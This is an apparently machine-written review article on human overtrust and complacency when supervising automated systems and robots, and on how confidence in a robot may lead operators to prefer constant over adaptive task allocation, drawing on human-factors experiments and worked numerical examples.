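# Overtrust and Complacency in Automated Systems: Why Confidence in a Robot Can Make Operators Prefer Constant Task Allocation

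## Trust, complacency and the division of work between people and machines

Overtrust in automation is trusting a machine beyond what it can do. Complacency is checking a machine less often than its failure rate and the stakes require, so that the person in charge misses a failure or catches it late. Both ideas belong to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, and much of the early work on them concerned pilots and industrial plant operators watching machines that mostly ran without them. They also matter for task allocation, the division of work between person and robot, which can stay constant throughout a task or change with circumstances. Operators who are very confident in a robot may prefer constant allocation even when a changing one gives better results or a lighter load.

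Suppose an operator supervises, from a screen, a mobile robot that is searching a damaged building for a victim. The robot can drive itself, or the operator can drive it with a joypad. Another task, on a second laptop, needs the operator's attention at unpredictable moments. The robot usually drives well, but noise occasionally corrupts the signal from the laser that measures the distance to walls and obstacles, and its driving gets worse. At the end, someone asks the operator whether the robot should always drive or hand back control at the hard moments.

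Apart from that closing question, the scene comes from real experiments. The search for a victim, the joypad and the second laptop come from *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021). The noisy laser comes from *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023), where participants knew that the noise and the second task would come but not exactly when. A noisy laser is a reason for the person to drive, while a burst of work on the second laptop is a reason for the robot to drive, and both can happen at once.

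### Constant, adaptive and adaptable allocation

Under constant allocation (also called static or fixed), the designer decides in advance whether the robot or the operator always drives, and nothing that happens during the search changes this. A person can therefore want a constant allocation out of too little trust in the robot as well as too much.

Under adaptive allocation, the system reallocates tasks between the operator and the machine. Software might pass the driving to the operator when the laser noise crosses a threshold, or take it back when the second task gets heavy. Johnson, writing on levels of automation, lists events, workload indices and performance as typical triggers. For factories, *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* cautions against leaving every change to the system, because a worker may know about an odd product condition or their own discomfort when the system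 has no data on either.

Under adaptable allocation, the operator changes how work is divided between person and machine. In the simulated task of *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a participant guides a robot across a grid and can press a button to switch between manual and automatic driving at any time. Under automatic control, patches of debris can make the robot slip into a neighbouring square, so the participant has a reason to take over near them.

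Experiments often compare these schemes. In *What to Automate*, Taylor and colleagues (2013) gave the operator of an unmanned ground vehicle static and adaptive forms of automated help. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* compared switching by the operator (human-initiative control) with switching by the robot (robot-initiative control) in a simulated office. In mixed-initiative control, either can switch.

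In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), navigation went better when the software could switch control modes than when only the operator could. People also finished the second task faster, about as fast as when they did that task on its own. The experimenters offer two explanations: practice had made people quicker at the second task, or operators felt confident enough in the robot to neglect it. One participant remarked that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful", but this is one person's testimony, and its link to the faster times is a tentative inference. Any neglect was not obviously a mistake, since the robot did well.

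### Trust and reliance

Judging that neglect requires separating what the operator expects of the robot from what the operator does about it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the driving to the robot or acting on its output. Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance, as when an operator trusts the robot but drives by hand because there is no time to engage the automation or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence,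 the operator's expectation of doing the same job well by hand.

In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed the literature and found that some people report high trust in a machine but choose manual control, while others report low trust but rely on a poor machine anyway, particularly when they are busy. This makes it hard to infer trust from a choice. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, treat trust in automated driving as the link between the properties of the system and the user's allocation decisions. Trust may well be one such link, but an operator's vote for "the robot always drives" does not show how much they trust the robot, let alone that they trust it too much.

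In research on alarms, reliance has the narrower meaning of accepting silence as a sign that all is well, and acting on an alarm is called compliance. The broader sense of reliance is more useful for describing the division of work.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. On a graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above it, and distrust, which other writers call undertrust, lies below it. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability, so with poor resolution a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the machine as a whole.

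The specificity of an operator's trust matters a good deal for allocation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the robot gets through 90% of corridors when its laser is clean and 50% when it is noisy, and that the laser is clean in four corridors out of five. Its average success rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. An operator who expects 82% everywhere is perfectly calibrated on average, but overtrusts the robot by 32 points in noisy corridors and undertrusts it by 8 in clean ones. A questionnaire about trust in the robot overall would not reveal either error.

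Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. According to Lee and See, overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effects on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation.

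### Complacency and automation bias

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions of complacency share three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring is less than is optimal or less than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. For example, in the search for the victim, the operator works through the second task without checking the robot, which has been stuck against a doorframe for two minutes.

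The middle condition is the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide how much checking is enough. One look a minute may be plenty for a robot that gets stuck once a day and far too little for one that gets stuck every five minutes beside a stairwell. Merritt and colleagues note that shifting attention from a highly reliable machine to one's own manual work may be rational. They also report a dispute over whether complacency can be inferred only after an error. Requiring an error seems somewhat circular to them, since it builds the assumed outcome into the definition. The alternative is to compare how often the person checks with an optimal rate. This avoids the circularity, but the researcher has to work out the optimal rate.

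Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, as when an operator approves a corridor recommended by the robot's route planner although the camera shows rubble across the floor. If the operator never looked at the screen while the robot drove into the rubble, that is complacency. The two are not sharply distinct. Drnec and colleagues treat them as related causes of misuse that both involve a lack of attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed two bodies of research that had developed separately and proposed a single model for both, centred on attention.

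### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that a task makes on the operator. Researchers measure it by asking people for ratings, observing how well they do on a second task, or recording bodily signals such as heart rate. The most familiar rating is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, the person also picks the scale that contributed more to the workload from each of the fifteen possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average.

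The separate scales can show differences that are lost in the average. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), a person and a robot shared a task with two parts, controlling position and controlling force, and participants tried all four ways of assigning the parts. The median rating of physical demand was 66.5 when the person did both and 3 when the robot did both. It was still 65.5 when the robot controlled only position, so controlling force was evidently the tiring part. Median mental demand was 60 with the person doing everything and 28 with the robot doing everything, but ratings varied so widely that this difference was not statistically reliable. The index can also register changes that have little to do with how hard the work is. In the second experiment of *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people were less frustrated and more satisfied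 with performance when the robot used a strategy that learned and adapted than when it used the two comparison strategies.

Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the demands on it fall, which would explain why people with too little to do perform badly. If so, a robot that always drives could leave its operator less able to step in.

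Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a task, what it means, and what is likely to happen next. The operator of the search robot has it if they can see that the robot has slowed down, understand that dust is confusing the laser, and foresee that the robot will clip the next doorway. An operator absorbed in the second task may have none of this when the robot hands back control.

### From Fitts's list to the leftover job

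A well-known precursor of constant task allocation is a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, which listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. According to the list, people are better at improvising and exercising judgement, for example, while machines are better at routine repetition and at applying force smoothly and precisely. Designers turned the list into a method of assigning each function of a system to whichever side does it better.

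A list like Fitts' compares people in general with machines in general. It doesn't account for an operator who is tired or a laser that has just become noisy, so designers make the comparison once, at the design stage, and the allocation stays constant. The method is still used as a starting point, and *Fitts' List Revisited* tested four fixed divisions of work about seventy years later.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that it was no longer enough to assign each task to whichever of person or machine does it better, because this ignores how the two work together and how to maintain the person's skill and motivation. Her paper concerns process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, leaving the operator to monitor the automation and do the tasks the designer could not work out how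 to automate. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe her "irony" as a solution that makes the problem worse, and they apply the term to their own field's remedies of training, procedures, design and automation.

Bainbridge gave several reasons for thinking that people are badly suited to the job automation leaves them. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the constant watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a plant uses a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check in real time that its decisions are right, which Bainbridge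 calls "an impossible task".

Taking over from an automated system is no easier than monitoring it. Manual skills fade without practice, and operators need time to build up a sense of the state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Yet a takeover usually happens when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter load. Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift and computer assistance when task loads are high, both of which require the division of work to change over time.

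Her argument needs adjusting before it applies to the search robot, because the half-hour limit concerns people with little to do, and the robot's operator is kept busy by a second task. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which the machine's reliability affected complacency only when operators had several tasks at once. A supervisor can therefore miss a failure because the work is monotonous or because another task has taken their attention, and a remedy for one cause may not help with the other.

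### When a fixed division is the sensible choice

An operator who says "the robot should always drive" may be making the mistake Bainbridge described in designers, assuming that a machine that copes with the easy stretches will cope with the hard ones. But the operator may also have good reasons. The robot may be better throughout, including in the hard moments. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) found that people preferred to let a robot decide who does what, and in their experiments the robot was better than a human worker at assigning the work. Predictability is also valuable. One participant in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) liked the non-adaptive robot because its speed and path stayed constant, though that experiment adapted the robot's behaviour rather than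 the division of work. A handover also takes attention, which an operator busy with a second task may not have to spare.

Operators who prefer constant task allocation give the same answer whether they overtrust the robot or have good reason for their preference. To tell them apart, one would need to know how the robot performs at the hard moments, what the operator expects of it at those moments, and how the person and robot together would have done if control had changed hands.

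## How confidence in a machine could shape the choice of allocation

An operator who lets the robot drive has compared, at least roughly, its driving with their own. John Lee and Neville Moray developed an influential account of that comparison by having people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operator could put each of the plant's two pumps and its heater under automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants in the 1992 experiment ran 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump stopped responding accurately on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

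### Trust set against self-confidence

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, restate it in a US Air Force report. Multiplied out, it reads:

trust now = 0.570 × trust before − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before + 0.062 × output now − 0.013 × output before

"Before" means on the previous trial. The fault is a code from 1 to 4 for the size of the pump's error, and output is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. More than half of the previous trial's trust carries over. If the largest fault occurs once and the operator keeps output steady, trust drops by about 3 points on that trial. Trust is still half a point lower on the next trial and 0.3 points lower on the one after.

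Trust alone did not settle who ran the pumps. In 1994 Lee and Moray added self-confidence. Operators tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in working by hand, and tended to work by hand when it did not. Raeth and Reising give the equation in this form:

automatic share now = φ × automatic share before + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual bias + A₃ × chance

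The automatic share is the part of the work that the operator leaves to the machine. Individual bias is how much the operator accepts automation in general. The weights φ, A₁, A₂ and A₃ set how much each term counts.

The evidence for the model comes from the same simulated plant. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. A further experiment replicated the result with different faults, and the individual biases in the model matched people's general attitudes to automation. However, past use is one of the predictors, and anyone who seldom switches is easy to predict from what they did last time. The fit also does not prove that trust caused the choices. Support from outside the plant is more mixed. Zhang, Chen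 and colleagues, in *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, asked ten drone operators who should do each of five subtasks. Trust predicted the answer for three subtasks and self-confidence for none, though ten people are too few to conclude much from the result for self-confidence.

The bias term, which represents a person's general attitude to automation, can strongly affect allocation. Raeth and Reising adapted the model to a simulated combat mission in which a pilot's decision aid fails twice. For an experienced pilot, they gave trust minus self-confidence a weight of 0.80 and the bias term a weight of 0.10. For an inexperienced pilot, the weights were 0.33 and 0.57. The experienced pilot gives the automation 67% of the work between the two failures and 14% during the second. The inexperienced pilot goes only from 57% to 34%. No pilots took part, so these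 numbers follow from the chosen weights. They do show that a settled attitude can keep someone's division of work fairly steady, with trust in the particular machine playing a smaller part.

Inertia can have the same effect. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, define preference as trust minus self-confidence, which changes as the operator gains experience. An operator using automatic control switches to manual only when preference falls below a negative threshold, and switches back only when it rises above a positive one. Gao and Lee fitted the model to data from 24 people who ran a pasteurisation simulation in four-minute trials, and it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. They chose some of the settings to fit the same data, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

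A threshold of 0.27 fitted well, with capability on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who is already using the automation, with a trust of 0.7 and a self-confidence of 0.9, has a preference (trust minus self-confidence) of −0.2. This has not crossed −0.27, so the operator stays on automatic control despite believing that they would do better by hand. When Gao and Lee removed the threshold, the fit fell to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching modes, whereas real participants nearly always spent a whole trial in one mode. A long spell of automatic control is therefore weak evidence of high trust.

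The subtraction also treats trust and self-confidence as separate quantities. Williams, in *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, models them as coupled and estimates both from people's behavior and self-reports.

### Why a trusted machine gets fewer looks

In the process-control experiments of *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. That judgment depends on how often they check the automation, so Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model of complacency is relevant here.

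In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, an operator with a second task has to take attention away from something, and a machine that has always worked seems the safest choice. How much attention the operator takes away depends on the machine's reliability and consistency, the person's attitudes, and circumstances such as how many other tasks compete. As long as the machine keeps working, looking away has no bad consequences, so the operator becomes a little readier to do it again. They compare this loop to "learned carelessness". A failure with consequences can bring the operator's attention back.

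An operator who checks a robot less often is more likely to miss its mistakes, and so to think it needs little checking. Suppose a search robot skips a doorway on 15% of the hard stretches of its route, and nothing on the screen records the mistake. An operator who watches all 20 hard stretches has about a 4% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.85^20). An operator who watches only five has about a 44% chance, and may conclude that the robot makes none.

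People react strongly to the failures they see. Yang and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Manzey's group in which participants had 20 good experiences with an automated system and one or two bad ones, and trust fell sharply after the bad ones. In their own experiment, 75 people each completed 40 trials. In each trial, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, got a recommendation from an imperfect automated aid, gave a final answer and rated their trust. Wrong recommendations changed trust more than right ones did, and trust fell further when the person's final answer was also wrong. An operator may therefore trust a robot for longer than its record justifies if its errors happen to do no harm, though recognizing pictures is quite different from operating a robot in a damaged building.

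In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation they did not trust more often than automation they trusted. This does not show that they checked the trusted controllers too little, and Moray and Inagaki raise the same objection to much complacency research.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence that attention withdrawn from a machine can drift to thoughts unrelated to the work instead of going to another task. In one simulator study of the approach to landing, pilots were more prone to mind wandering at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. The review leaves open whether complacency causes mind wandering or mind wandering makes complacency more likely. Either way, the operator sees less of the robot when it performs poorly, which is the information that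 matters for choosing an allocation.

### From relying on the robot to preferring constant allocation

Neither theory addresses how people choose an allocation scheme. Lee and Moray's pasteurisation operators decided on each trial whether a pump should run itself. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes static automation, which is always present, from dynamic automation, which comes and goes. The operators had dynamic automation, and Lee and Moray did not ask whether they would have preferred static automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's model concerns where people look.

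The link between confidence in the robot and a preference for constant allocation is an inference. A confident operator expects the robot to cope with the hard stretches, so taking them over seems to gain little. Each handover still takes effort, since the operator must drop the second task, work out where the robot is and pick up the joypad. The operator may therefore prefer to leave the robot in charge throughout.

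In an invented example, a route has 20 hard segments. The robot fails on 15% of them, the operator on 5%, and each failure loses 10 points. Under adaptive allocation, the operator drives every hard segment, and each handover, including the return of control to the robot, loses 0.5 points. The easy segments lose the same number of points either way, so they are left out. If the robot always drives, the expected loss is 20 × 0.15 × 10 = 30 points. If the operator takes the hard segments, it is 20 × 0.05 × 10 = 10 points from failures plus 20 × 0.5 = 10 from handovers, or 20 in total. Adaptive allocation is better by 10 points.

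An operator who believes the robot fails on only 2% of the hard segments makes the same calculation with that rate. They expect to lose 4 points if the robot always drives and 20 if they keep taking over, so they prefer constant allocation by a wide margin. The table gives the expected losses at four failure rates.

| Robot's failure rate on hard segments | Cost if the robot always drives | Cost if the operator takes the hard segments |
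|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 20 |
| 8% | 16 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 15% | 30 | 20 |

If the robot's true failure rate is 8%, an operator who believes it is 2% still overtrusts the robot but is right to prefer constant allocation, because the two schemes break even at 10%. In general, constant allocation loses fewer points as long as the robot's failure rate exceeds the operator's by less than the penalty for a handover divided by the penalty for a failure. Here that margin is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 percentage points. If the penalty for a failure were 50 points, because the route ran beside an open stairwell, the margin would shrink to 1 percentage point and the break-even rate would fall to 6%. The result depends heavily on the handover penalty, which is invented like the other numbers, so experiments that measure the loss from changing the allocation are important.

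The inference also depends on when the handovers come. In the example, the operator has to take every hard segment, including the 85% that the robot would have got through. If software could tell exactly when the robot was about to fail and called the operator only then, an operator who believes the failure rate is 2% would expect 0.4 calls on the whole route. Each call would lose 0.5 points for the handover and another 0.5 for the chance that the operator fails too. The operator would therefore expect to lose 0.4 points in all under adaptive allocation, against 4 under constant allocation, so even a badly overtrusting operator should prefer the adaptive scheme. Confidence in the robot is a reason to reject adaptive allocation only when the operator expects calls when the robot would have managed. Real triggers, such as laser noise crossing a limit or a burst of work on the second laptop,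 are likely to produce many such calls.

Operators' confidence in their own driving also affects the choice. Suppose an operator knows that the robot fails on 15% of the hard segments but thinks they would fail on 12% themselves, when their true rate is 5%. They expect to lose 34 points under adaptive allocation, 24 from failures and 10 from handovers, compared with 30 under constant allocation. They prefer constant allocation because they underrate their own driving, not because they overtrust the robot.

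That mistake may be hard to correct. In Gao and Lee's pasteurisation data, people could learn how well they controlled the plant by hand only while controlling it by hand. In their simulations, giving operators a low opinion of their own ability changed the pattern of reliance a good deal. A low opinion of the automation had little effect, because every trial began under automatic control and the simulated operators soon saw how it performed. An operator whose robot always drives gets no practice that might raise a low estimate of their own skill.

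Overtrust lasts longer when the robot's performance is harder to observe. In Gao and Lee's model, belief moves a fraction of the way towards the truth at each step. The fraction that fitted their data was a half for people who heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant and a tenth for people who heard meaningless noise. If the operator starts by believing the failure rate is 2% when it is really 15%, the belief passes the 10% break-even point after two steps with a fraction of a half and after ten steps with a tenth. An operator busy with a second laptop is probably more like the people who heard noise, but nobody in that experiment was looking away from a robot, and combining the two theories is a further inference.

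### Preferring constant allocation without overtrust

An operator can know the robot's failure rate exactly and still prefer a constant division of work. To test whether this preference comes from overtrust, researchers can show the operator the robot's record on the hard segments alongside the operator's own, then ask again. The preference should weaken if it came from overtrust, at least if the robot's record is worse than the break-even point. An operator who had already allowed for the failures should keep the preference, though the test cannot identify the reason for it.

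Predictability is a likely reason, besides confidence in the robot, for preferring constant allocation. Raeth and Reising use Muir's definition of trust, in which one component is the expectation of constancy, and conclude that automation should not surprise the pilot. Gouraud and colleagues cite power-plant operators who avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing". A researcher could test whether an operator wants predictability by keeping the changes in allocation but showing them in advance, for example by marking on the map, before the search begins, the doorways where the robot will hand over control. An operator who dislikes surprises should accept the marked handovers, while one who believes the robot can manage the doorways should find them as pointless as unmarked ones. In one of its two approaches, the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate program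 similarly had the crew define before the mission what the automation would do in each phase.

Handovers between operator and robot also make it less clear who is responsible for a failure. If the robot hits a doorframe three seconds after the operator takes the joypad, either could be blamed, whereas there is less to dispute if the robot always drives. Raeth and Reising insist that pilots bear the ultimate responsibility for the mission, but they base this on the nature of the job and offer no measurements. A researcher could separate concern about blame from overtrust by keeping the robot and the handovers the same and telling only some operators that they won't be held responsible for anything that happens in the first ten seconds after a handover. Operators who were worried about blame should then become more willing to accept adaptive allocation. The rule should make little difference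 to operators who overtrust the robot, since they expect almost no failures.

The worked example already includes the effort of switching as the handover cost, which some operators may find much higher than 0.5. Gao and Lee's participants, who stayed in one mode for whole trials, may have been avoiding that effort, or they may have had no reason to change. The model's threshold describes this reluctance but doesn't explain it. Easier handovers would help to separate effort from overtrust. If an operator knows the robot's 15% failure rate but puts the handover cost at 1.2 points, adaptive allocation totals 34 points against 30, and they prefer the robot to drive throughout. If the designers made handovers effortless, the comparison would become 10 against 30, and this operator would prefer adaptive allocation. An operator who believes the failure rate is 2% would still prefer the robot to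 drive throughout, because their comparison would be 10 against 4.

Finally, some people may object to software deciding who drives. Gouraud and colleagues list a reduced sense of control among the effects of automated environments on operators. Operators who object may prefer either kind of constant allocation. They may want to do all the driving, or they may be content to leave it to the robot because they made that decision themselves and the software won't change it. The Pilot's Associate program's other approach estimated the pilot's workload during the mission and proposed changes, which the pilot could deny. An operator who dislikes losing control should welcome such a veto, or an adaptable scheme.

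An overtrusting operator might also accept the adaptable scheme, since they never expect to press the button. Researchers therefore can't learn much from acceptance alone and have to watch what happens on the hard segments. An operator who wanted control and judges the robot correctly can be expected to take over there, and one who overtrusts the robot to leave it driving.

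## Laboratory experiments on how well people monitor automation

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured how closely people watch a machine that mostly works. Many have used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that puts several of a pilot's jobs on one computer screen. The participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and switches pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at a set level. The screen also shows engine gauges, whose pointers sometimes move out of the normal range. In the monitoring experiments, software monitors the gauges and corrects these malfunctions. Occasionally it misses one, and the participant has to notice and press a key. Because the target never stops drifting, checking the gauges takes attention away from tracking it.

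### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do these jobs for four 30-minute sessions. The software's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it caught, stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people detected about 82% of the software's failures when its reliability varied and about 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

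Detection was worse when the software's reliability was constant than when it alternated. The number of failures cannot explain this, because people whose software stayed at the low level met more failures than people whose software alternated. Perhaps people settle early on a rate of checking and keep to it unless the machine's behaviour changes noticeably, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

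The effect appeared only when participants had competing tasks. When they had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Boredom in front of a quiet display, which worried Bainbridge, is an unlikely cause here because the participants who missed failures were busy with the target and the fuel.

Constant reliability is easy to confuse with constant allocation. Reliability is how often the software catches a malfunction, while allocation is who has the job of catching it. In this experiment the software monitored the gauges throughout the automated period in every condition, and the person backed it up while tracking the target and managing the fuel. Allocation was therefore constant even for the people who detected 82% of the failures, so the gap between 82% and 33% does not show that constant allocation makes people complacent or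 that adaptive allocation would help. Testing either claim requires changing who does the job, for example by returning the gauges to manual control for a while.

### A single failure, and gauges in the centre of view

Software that misses one malfunction in eight is much less reliable than most equipment that people supervise at work. In Molloy and Parasuraman's (1996) *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, the software failed only once in a session. When participants also had to track the target and manage the fuel, only about half noticed the failure. Fewer noticed it late in the session than early. Frequent failures therefore don't explain the poor detection found in 1993, and the decline over time fits the idea that people check less after a period without failures.

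People might also have missed failures because of the screen layout. In the earlier experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the display and the manual tasks in the middle, so people may have been looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Six people had software with a constant reliability of 87.5%, and six had software whose reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. In the last 20 minutes of the fourth session, the experimenters switched the software off to imitate a catastrophic breakdown.

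Monitoring was again inefficient when the automation's reliability was constant, but not when it varied. Singh and colleagues concluded that placing an automated task in the centre of the screen does not prevent monitoring failures. That is a strong conclusion to draw from twelve people. All of them had the gauges in the centre, so the comparison with the edge of the screen depends on earlier experiments. Still, the result makes it less likely that distance on the screen was the only cause of the failures, and it suggests that an operator could miss what a robot's camera shows even with the picture right in front of them.

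### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers interpreted such results. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), they argued that a missed failure proves complacency only if the operator looked at the machine less often than an optimal observer would have. An operator with two other jobs will miss some failures however sensibly they divide their attention. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki argued that calling such operators complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

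Whether a detection rate indicates complacency depends on how often the operator should check. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a gauge stays out of range for ten seconds and that the best compromise among the three tasks is to look at it every 20 seconds. An operator who does this catches half the failures and is not complacent. An operator who looks every 30 seconds catches a third, and one who looks every 12 seconds catches 83%. These last two rates are almost the same as those of 1993, but in this example the operator who looks every 12 seconds checks too often and neglects the target and the fuel.

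If the people whose automation varied in reliability had been checking it too much, their other tasks should have suffered. Singh and colleagues looked for such a trade-off and found no evidence of one, although it would have to be large to show up among twelve people. This suggests that the people whose automation had constant reliability could have checked it more without doing much worse on their other tasks.

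In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modeled how efficient each way of dividing attention is in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently. This seems to support the charge of complacency, but these participants' monitoring became more efficient over time. If the automation's success had been teaching them to look away, their monitoring should have become less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that complacency was the reason for the poor monitoring.

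*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) recorded people's eye movements, which avoids having to infer where they looked from what they missed. The 96 participants monitored several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They spread their attention about equally over the three, and their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson's model would recommend equal attention, but people who had not worked out which display was least reliable would also look at all three equally. Either way, the participants kept watching the most reliable display, contrary to a simple version of the complacency theory.

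The same participants detected fewer failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A miss is harder to notice than a false alarm because the screen still looks normal, as when the search robot skips a doorway without reporting it.

### Counting the checks

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin found a way to measure how thoroughly people check an automated aid. Participants supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft, and the aid diagnoses each fault that occurs. The data needed to verify a diagnosis, such as tank levels and flow rates, are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each click reveals a value for ten seconds. The computer logs the clicks, so the experimenters can compare what a participant checked with what a full check required.

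Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, summarise the group's earlier experiments, including one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). Between 20% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis after a period in which the aid had worked properly. These participants had checked less of the data than those who caught the error. This comparison is a better reply to Moray and Inagaki than a detection rate, because it measures checking against a standard and links it to errors. But the experimenters chose that standard, a full check, and warned participants always to verify the aid. An optimal observer with other tasks might reasonably skip a check occasionally.

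In their own experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues tested 88 engineering students, who first spent about four hours learning to find and repair faults without the diagnostic aid and then had to pass a test. While supervising the system, the students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All of them then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

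| | No earlier failure (44 people) | One earlier failure (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 (20.4%) | 2 (4.5%) |

Experiencing one failure made people much less likely to accept the next. The number of correct diagnoses had no reliable effect, whereas the loop theory, in which each success makes people a little readier to look away, would predict more errors after 20 successes than after 5. Among the people who worked with the aid for the longer period, checking also did not decline reliably over the two-hour session's four blocks. Those who had an early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary data on average, compared with 92.0% for those who did not.

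Trust ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while checking stayed close to complete throughout. Someone whose trust has recovered may therefore keep verifying the machine, out of habit or because they remember the failure. An operator's trust rating is an unreliable guide to how often they look at the robot.

People can also look at the right data without taking it in. Of the 11 people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped some of the data. The other 5 had opened everything they needed, but 4 of them could not correctly report afterwards what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 had a similar gap in their memory. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and because of it neither clicks nor eye movements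 fully measure monitoring. Eleven errors are too few to estimate how common it is.

People may also learn too narrow a lesson from a failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports an experiment with 24 people. Those whose training included missed alarms became less complacent about the alarms, but not about the aid's diagnoses. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was specific to one function.

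### Following a robot that has already made a mistake

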